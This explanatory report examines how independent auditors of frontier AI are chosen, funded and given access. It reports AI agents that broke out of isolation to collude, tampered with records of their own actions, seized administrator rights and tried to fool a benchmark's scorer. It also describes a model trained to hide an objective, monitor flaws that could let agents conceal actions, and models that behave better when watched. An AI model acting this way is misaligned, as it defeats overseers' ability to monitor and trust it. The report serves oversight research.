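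Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Those plants faced the greatest risk from honest auditors, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

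Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Auditors' readings rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can top up the auditor's fee with a bribe.

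### What carries over to a small market

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, but the failure of Gujarat's old audit system may offer the clearest lesson for AI. California's new registry of AI auditors resembles Gujarat's certificates. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for listed companies. But rotation does little if the company picks the replacement, and Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop false reporting.

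Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations with different specialisms. If only three evaluators were qualified to test a model's knowledge of biology, a random draw would send each of them back to the same developer about every third test. An evaluator could no longer win work by being lenient, but it would still have reason to stay on good terms with a developer it would soon test again. The developer would also have to give access to whichever evaluator was drawn, which it currently has no general duty to do.

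Back-checks should transfer more easily. A stored checkpoint doesn't change from week to week as a factory's effluent does, so a second team can send the same requests to the same model. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditors, so a persistent gap between their readings was strong evidence of false reporting. But two teams that look for deception in a model by different methods might honestly disagree. Back-checks are therefore better suited to scoring recorded answers than to open-ended investigations.

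The effect on pollution is the least likely to carry over to frontier AI. Gujarat's factories responded to more honest audits because the regulator could punish them, but frontier developers mostly decide for themselves what to do about a bad finding.

### The terms evaluators have proposed

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires enough access, computing power and time for a thorough assessment. It also requires the evaluator to control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results, and to be open about its methods. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes that the evaluator already has access. An evaluation could therefore meet every condition even if the evaluator worried about getting access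 to the next model.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings, and should disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. The letter also calls for safeguards against retaliation, including protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that stays secure even if the evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion.

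The letter doesn't forbid a developer to pay its evaluator a flat fee. But if the developer can hire someone else next time, the evaluator's future income still depends partly on its findings. Funding that continues after a bad report would deal with this problem, though the letter doesn't specify who should provide it.

Evaluators also have an interest in these rules. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio helped write AEF-1. A ban on other business with developers would have little effect on a nonprofit research group, but it would exclude most large consulting firms that advise AI companies. That doesn't make the ban wrong, and the Enron scandal is a good argument for it.

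### How current arrangements measure up

Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, does not appear to meet the letter's terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 that includes a joint business group. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A joint business group surely counts as "significant" business, though the letter doesn't define the term. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, citing the importance and urgency of the work. Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee by upsetting Anthropic, though none of this shows that its staff will be lenient.

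METR has less to lose financially. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach, and it tested Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. With fewer than 50 full-time staff, it could probably survive financially if it fell out with any one developer. But it could not buy a substitute for access to that developer's internal systems, so it still has a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

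Transluce and its staff also take no payment for their pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Adan and colleagues would count this support as a form of dependence, because in their framework evaluators control their own resources only if a provider can't withdraw them at will. A philanthropic grant therefore counts in full, but a company's computing credits count only in part. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the framework's definitions, which count being able to test without risking access as part of independence.

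OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to vet outsiders before showing them unreleased models. But conflict-of-interest checks are meant to protect people who rely on the audit, and here the audited company decides who passes. OpenAI could use the checks to keep out a known critic. Outsiders could at least see how often OpenAI refused staff if it had to give written reasons for each refusal and Transluce could publish the count.

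Cooling-off periods, which restrict the jobs people can take after an assignment, can also protect either the developer or the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the ways to protect a developer's intellectual property. A cooling-off period for that purpose would stop evaluators from taking secrets to a competitor, while one meant to reduce bias would have to stop them from going to work for the developer they had just assessed. Transluce's published terms for its pilot mention neither kind.

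### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also fund the test on which it later reports a score. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, but Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December, in a revised version of its paper. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on the test. No earlier model had scored more than about 2 per cent.

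In January 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong complained that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred disclosure until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material it could access.

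There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. The released o3 scored only about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but Epoch used a different set of problems and OpenAI may have used more computing power, so the gap doesn't show that the first score was dishonest. The secrecy was still unfair to the mathematicians, because they had no chance to decide whether to do this work for OpenAI.

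### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

The three gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.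 He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all mishandled sensitive information. It told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In its public statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI describes a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own letter. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally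 keeps employment matters private.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. An employer can have good reasons not to publish personnel files, but withholding them prevents anyone else from checking its story. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three what the additional breach was. METR declined to comment. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

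The Forum's letter requests protection from retaliation for evaluators, but not for the employees who talk to them. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say little. A written list of what they can share would help careful employees stay within the rules and make it harder for a company to invent a violation. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Employees could use the same channel to make complaints.

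### Shared funders and careers

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that having a charity between an evaluator and the industry doesn't by itself make the evaluator independent. He writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators. Many of these charities have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing an AI catastrophe.

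His examples include Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley previously worked for OpenAI, for a philanthropic funder, and for a university research centre that received effective altruist money. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy sets a test for the staff on an assessment: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all their potential conflicts would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR's funders too, and asks how readers would feel about a similar arrangement for inspecting BP and Shell.

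He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former AI company employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that the problem is the structure and how the public sees it, whatever the individuals intend. A better reply is that he documents connections but doesn't show that they biased any finding. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face breach revealed the scale of an incident that was deeply embarrassing to OpenAI. Also, many people who can audit a frontier model learned how at AI companies or safety organisations, so a strict rule against such ties would disqualify many of the competent auditors.

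The ties he describes could have opposite effects, since industry links might make an evaluator lenient and donors who fear a catastrophe might make it severe. They are more likely to reinforce each other when evaluators decide what to test. An evaluator whose donors and former colleagues all worry about models escaping human control may examine that risk thoroughly and never test for others. Hiring evaluators with different backgrounds might correct this, but disclosing the funders wouldn't. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* also suggests that no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator and that AI companies should hold no seats on its board.

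### Who else could choose and pay?

The main alternatives remove different sources of bias.

| Arrangement | What it would improve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funding | The evaluator needs no fee from the developer | The developer still chooses the evaluator, and donors may have their own interests |
| A pooled fund that selects auditors | No developer can reward a lenient auditor with more work | The companies may influence whoever runs the fund |
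| Random assignment | Nobody can pick an auditor for its leniency | Evaluators will meet the same few developers again |
| Public funding | The evaluator's income doesn't depend on the industry or its investors | Politicians control the budget, and developers may still control access |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund. Developers might each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both select and pay the assessors. It has to do both because, as Duflo and colleagues point out, companies that paid into a pool but still chose their own auditors could keep seeking out favourable ones.

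The fund would then need protection from its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. That might be the quickest way to start, but a company that disliked the fund's auditors could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent this, though it would require legislation.

Public funding doesn't guarantee evaluators an equal say either. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but had no documented part in running a model. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed may also prefer reports that don't criticize them.

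The arrangement closest to what worked in Gujarat would combine a pooled fund of compulsory contributions, random assignment where enough evaluators are qualified, and random back-checks in all cases. If only one evaluator has the necessary expertise, the fund could appoint that evaluator and have a different team rescore a sample of its results.

### When a model does the grading

Bias can also come from the software that scores the answers. Evaluators often use one language model to grade another because there is too much text for people to read. Charnock and colleagues note that in the Hugging Face investigation, the incident was so large that METR and Redwood had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

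A grader may favour answers that resemble its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared automated judges with human ones. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own answers one about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias.

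*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more strongly it preferred that writing. Removing the models' names from the answers may therefore not be enough to blind an automated grader. The experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the bias is in current graders.

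Failure First's *Evaluator calibration disclosure standard* proposes that benchmarks disclose this conflict alongside their results, for example when an OpenAI model grades both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. It also proposes naming the exact version of the grader, because a developer can update a model without changing its name.

In a safety audit, the grader usually decides whether an answer gave dangerous help. If it scores familiar-sounding text more leniently, the audit will understate the failure rate of models from the grader's own family. An auditor can test for this by having graders from different developers score the same answers, and by having people score a random sample and every answer on which the graders disagree. Those people should not know which model wrote an answer or how the automated graders scored it.

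## How do limits on access change what an audit can show?

Access determines which claims an auditor can test and which it has to take on trust. Even an auditor with no ties to the developer can clear a dangerous model if the developer shows it too little. In the power-grid case, the auditing firm could only send requests and read the answers. It could count the harmful answers, but it couldn't learn whether the developer had trained the model on very similar requests, or whether employees already knew a way around the safeguards.

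### What each kind of access can test

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs, which suits testing claims about behaviour. One harmful answer disproves a claim that the model never gives any, but a thousand harmless answers don't show how it would respond to different wording. The safeguards on a released product can also hide what the underlying model is capable of. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can get closer to a model's upper limits by querying a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, with the safety filters switched off.

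Many models write out raw reasoning while working towards an answer, and developers often hide or summarise this text for ordinary users. An evaluator who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. Claims about why a model did something depend heavily on this text, although it may leave out considerations that affected the answer.

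Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. An evaluator can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a rare answer is without drawing thousands of samples. White-box access gives a full view of the internals. Gradients show how small changes to an input would alter the output, so a program can search for wording that defeats a safeguard instead of guessing. Activations, the values inside the model as it runs, may reveal information that the model represents but does not include in its output. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further. If a little fine-tuning produces a skill at designing malware, the developer would have difficulty arguing that the model was far from having that skill.

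An evaluator needs checkpoints and training data to support claims about how a behaviour arose, because the finished model's answers don't reveal its training history. The evaluator can compare checkpoints to find roughly when a model began to cheat on its tasks, then examine what training rewarded at that point. They can also check whether the training data included questions later used to test the model.

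Auditors need internal documents to check claims about the company. An auditor cannot learn from querying a model whether managers ignored a warning or shortened a test to meet a launch date, but might learn it from emails, test logs and minutes. Employees can tell an auditor which documents exist and what is missing from them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees can be mistaken or guarded, so an auditor should check what they say against records where possible.

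### Time and computing power

Full access is of little use to an evaluator who has it for only an afternoon. Charnock and colleagues therefore count time as a separate dimension of access. In practice, evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators under time pressure tend to use the tests they already have, because designing and debugging new ones takes longer. They may miss a dangerous ability, but they may also overstate one if they don't have time to notice a fault in a test, so a longer evaluation can protect the developer too.

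Computing power limits how much testing can be done in that time. Suppose the power-grid firm had measured a failure rate of 0.7 per cent and wanted a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely below the claimed 1 per cent. It would have needed more than 4,000 requests instead of 300. A cap on daily requests could have prevented the firm from making that many, even though the contract provided for access to the model.

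### The case against black-box audits

In 2024, Stephen Casper and co-authors argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They reasoned that there are too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor working by trial and error may never find the one phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. An auditor that does find a failure learns little about its cause from the outputs alone, so it can't tell whether a repair has removed the problem or just blocked one wording. White-box access allows stronger attacks, closer study of the model's workings and fine-tuning. They also discuss "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documentation and the developer's own findings, which helps auditors decide where to look.

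Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a short note by one of the participating groups, argues that an audit should establish why a model behaves as it does. Apollo Research (2026) has since added that auditors should also examine a model's internals because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

Casper and co-authors argue persuasively about what black-box audits can't do, but their case is less conclusive about how much white-box audits achieve, because the methods for interpreting a model's internals are still immature. They compared techniques and did not run rival audits of the same model. Since readers can't interpret an audit's result without knowing the access and methods used, they also recommended that auditors disclose both, which auditors can do today whatever access they have.

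### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic researchers came closer to a direct comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated scorers that grade answers during training, by exploiting their errors. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to avoid admitting what it was doing. The model also exploited errors that were described in the documents but left out of this later training, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not just the specific behaviours it was trained on.

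Four teams had three days to find a model's objective, which none of them knew beforehand. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective using a mixture of interpretability tools, probing questions and data searches. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

One game proves that auditors can sometimes uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but it doesn't prove that the extra access helped them. If exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The winning teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The data included documents describing the errors that the model exploited, a clue that might not exist if a flaw arose by accident.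 The teams also knew there was something to find, while a real auditor may be examining a sound model.

The game has an advantage over a real audit because the organisers knew which flaw they had planted. If researchers planted many different flaws and had several teams with different access look for each one, they could estimate how often each kind of audit finds a flaw.

### What a clean audit is worth

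That detection rate determines how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a serious flaw, and *d* the probability that the audit finds the flaw if it exists. Assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. Then the probability that a model has the flaw despite a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The chance that a model with a clean audit result is flawed equals the share of all models that have a flaw the audit misses, divided by the share that come out clean. If 20 of 100 models are flawed and the audit has a detection rate of 0.3, it catches six. The other 14 pass along with the 80 sound models, so 14 of the 94 clean results are wrong, or about 15 per cent. With a detection rate of 0.9, only two flawed models pass, and 2 of the 82 clean results are wrong, or about 2 per cent. A developer could announce in either case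 that an independent auditor had found no serious flaw, but a clean result from the first audit lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20 per cent to about 15.

Repeating a weak audit may not help much, because two teams that send similar requests to the same black box will probably miss the same flaws. If the two audits were independent and each detected 30 per cent of flaws, together they would detect 51 per cent, which would lower the remaining risk to about 11 per cent.

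Nobody knows *d* for a real audit of a frontier model, and it varies by flaw. An audit could be very good at finding dangerous chemistry answers and have no chance of finding a hidden objective. The formula therefore can't put a precise figure on a published report, but it does show why an honest developer can benefit from deep access. If a shallow audit clears nearly every model, passing it does little to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

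### How much access is "appropriate"?

The AI Assurance Levels, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, are one of two proposals from January 2026 that would make these differences visible. AAL-1 represents the best of current practice. It mainly covers a particular system's properties and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI generally, and they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, which aren't yet feasible, auditors would take progressively less for granted.

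The other proposal concerns the EU's Code of Practice, which promises external evaluators "appropriate" access without saying what that includes. According to the Code, appropriate may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match each of these phrases to an access level:

| Level | Model access | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
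|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

This is their reading of the Code, and the European Commission hasn't adopted it. It would at least stop a developer from describing a week of queries and a month of access to the weights in the same words. But "best practice" would then mean what companies already do, so a developer could give an evaluator the least access on the scale and still claim to follow it. The suggestions in the last column help more because they tie access to the model's risk.

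### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case of outside investigators whose access kept changing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they received and when in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the attack. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the cybersecurity benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs.

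The investigators expected to spend two days on site. For that visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can show how the attackers behaved, but it is a poor guide to how many other agents knew of the attack and stayed out. OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month, after they had reported gaps in the evidence. They received 1,196 transcripts only on the last visit, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

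To test whether this larger collection was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Any auditor who depends on records chosen by the developer could run a similar check. The investigators still had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

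The evidence Wijk and colleagues did get was far richer than black-box testing could have produced. It showed that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. Access to the agents' raw reasoning also changed the account of their motive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

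Computing power mattered almost as much as the records. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit at their request from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. The investigators also used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was five million, reading all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts once would have taken about two hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last.

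The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an attacking agent hid a malicious change behind an innocuous description, the AI analyst did not explicitly identify this as deceptive. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

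More time would have allowed more human checking, but some doubts would have remained under any access agreement. Attacking agents had tampered with the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but they can't rule it out.

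OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the public one was limited to 30 and paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They also acknowledge that METR needs to stay on good terms with developers, and that they worry a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A reader can't tell which passages were affected, but most auditors don't disclose this kind of pressure at all.

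The Indian Express reported that the inquiry focused on one week of a two-month episode, and quoted critics who saw too little oversight of the industry. The inquiry also did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. Studying that would require running the models involved and analysing their training data, and METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to do both.

On the available evidence, OpenAI cooperated. It answered questions, supplied new data and let the investigators return twice, which made their report much better. But it was not obliged to do any of this. If OpenAI had limited the investigators to the original two days, they would have had to write their report from the smaller, selected set of transcripts.

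### Employee-like access at Anthropic and OpenAI

The embedding programmes that followed were meant to replace such improvisation with agreed terms. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI each have six people, so their other terms are easy to compare. The details come from Reuters and two UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

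| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Four claims about whether models subvert controls |
| Material | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with alignment colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest others |
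| Limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | OpenAI can cite technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property |

Anthropic starts from broad access and lists exceptions, while OpenAI starts from a task and grants what it considers relevant. Both methods leave gaps. Anthropic's ban on sharing architectural details could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, but METR knows about this limit in advance. Apollo will find out what OpenAI withholds as it makes requests, and much of what an AI company owns could count as intellectual property. However, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

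The rules on conversations differ even more. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. According to the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. Requiring confirmation guards against publishing a misunderstanding, but an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly can't do so under the approval rule.

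For its work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, METR can query checkpoints and read the training, test and monitoring records. Transluce will see the results of the alignment tests it reviews. In its planned follow-up, it would also learn how those results inform release decisions, which would bring it closer to auditing the company.

Limited access can be enough to support a limited claim. Apollo will see training data and rewards, which are the right evidence for testing whether training rewarded subversion. Its claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use is harder to test, because a single overlooked attempt would disprove it. If Apollo drew 10,000 sessions at random and correctly found no attempts, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that attempts occurred in fewer than about 1 in 3,300 sessions. If OpenAI chose the sessions, Apollo could say nothing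 about the rest, however many it reviewed.

### Secrecy, security and refused requests

Von Arx objects that OpenAI's assessors have no access to Slack, where employees talk. She finds it absurd to call someone an employee if they can speak only to approved colleagues. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can give each assessor different terms. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalls that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access after Sam Altman had already promised them employee-like access. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, answers that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for the claims under review.

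Anthropic's broader terms have critics too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because employee-level access brings employee-level volumes of paperwork and a small team will spend most of its time keeping up. Krell is right that whatever the team doesn't reach will go unreviewed, but a team is still better placed if it can choose where to look.

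Companies have real security reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its architecture, and that someone who studies safety filters closely will learn how to get past them. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Safeguards also take up the time of staff who may have no experience running them. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that companies could probably manage the risk with precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and software interfaces that allow white-box tests without handing over the weights.

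Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, use the term "mutual privacy" for arrangements that protect both developers and evaluators. An evaluator may need to keep its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise look for ways to conduct remote evaluations that protect both evaluators and proprietary model data. Tools that let one party run calculations on data it can't read could eventually help, but Charnock and colleagues consider them too inefficient and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

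A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggests that a company can give auditors deep access while keeping tight security. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes, which would require further access.

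Escorting evaluators and having them use company devices directly reduces the risk of theft. Letting them speak only to approved employees is harder to justify that way, since those employees may know just as many secrets as their colleagues. Evaluators could speak to anyone if the company had written rules on what staff may share.

Some refusals of access will be reasonable, but outsiders often can't tell which. Apollo Research suggests that a third party could inspect sensitive material from a training run and publish only its conclusion, which would help when the developer objects to public disclosure. If the developer won't show the material even to the auditor, the auditor has to narrow its finding. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess at OpenAI. For example, if OpenAI withheld the reward data, Apollo could report that it found no sign of subversion in its other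 tests, but it should describe the claim about training as untested.

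## How accurate can an evaluation of a frontier model be?

Even an auditor with all the access it wants can miss a real danger or report one that isn't there. Missing a danger mostly harms the public, while a false alarm mainly harms the developer and customers waiting for the product.

With a fixed amount of testing, an auditor can usually make wrongful acceptances rarer only by making wrongful rejections more common, and vice versa. In the power-grid case, the firm sends 300 requests to check a claimed failure rate below 1 per cent. If it accepts the claim only when the results rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence, it must see no failures, and it would reject safeguards with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent about 78 per cent of the time. If it instead rejects the claim only when the results rule out a rate of 1 per cent or less with the same confidence, it must see at least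 seven failures, and it would accept safeguards with a true failure rate of 2 per cent about 60 per cent of the time. Which rule is fairer can't be determined by statistics alone, because it depends on how much worse a missed danger would be than a delayed release.

### From a score to a claim about the world

A test score supports a conclusion beyond the test itself only if the task measures the intended ability, the evaluator has drawn out what the model can do, the sample is large enough and the results carry over to real use. Strength in one respect doesn't make up for weakness in another, so even a sample of a million chemistry trivia questions wouldn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

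A task has construct validity if it measures what the evaluator intends. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define the concept they are measuring before they start, state what the definition leaves out and explain why the chosen tasks represent that concept. The network consists of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its guide warns that automated grading can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Many benchmarks fall short of such advice. In 2025, Andrew Bean and co-authors reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models.

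Poor validity can cause both false alarms and missed dangers. A model that saw the questions in training may score well from memory, and one that finds a solution file left in the test environment may score well by copying it. If the test is for a dangerous skill, either high score is a false alarm. A quiz that is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones may hide a dangerous advance.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort used to bring out the most a model can do. Too little of it makes a model look less capable than it is. For example, a model that completes a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts will complete it at least once in ten independent attempts about 40 per cent of the time. A report that gives only the single-attempt score understates what an attacker who can try repeatedly could achieve. The result can also depend on how long the model reasons, whether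 its safety filters are on and which company runs it, since some providers use compressed versions that perform worse.

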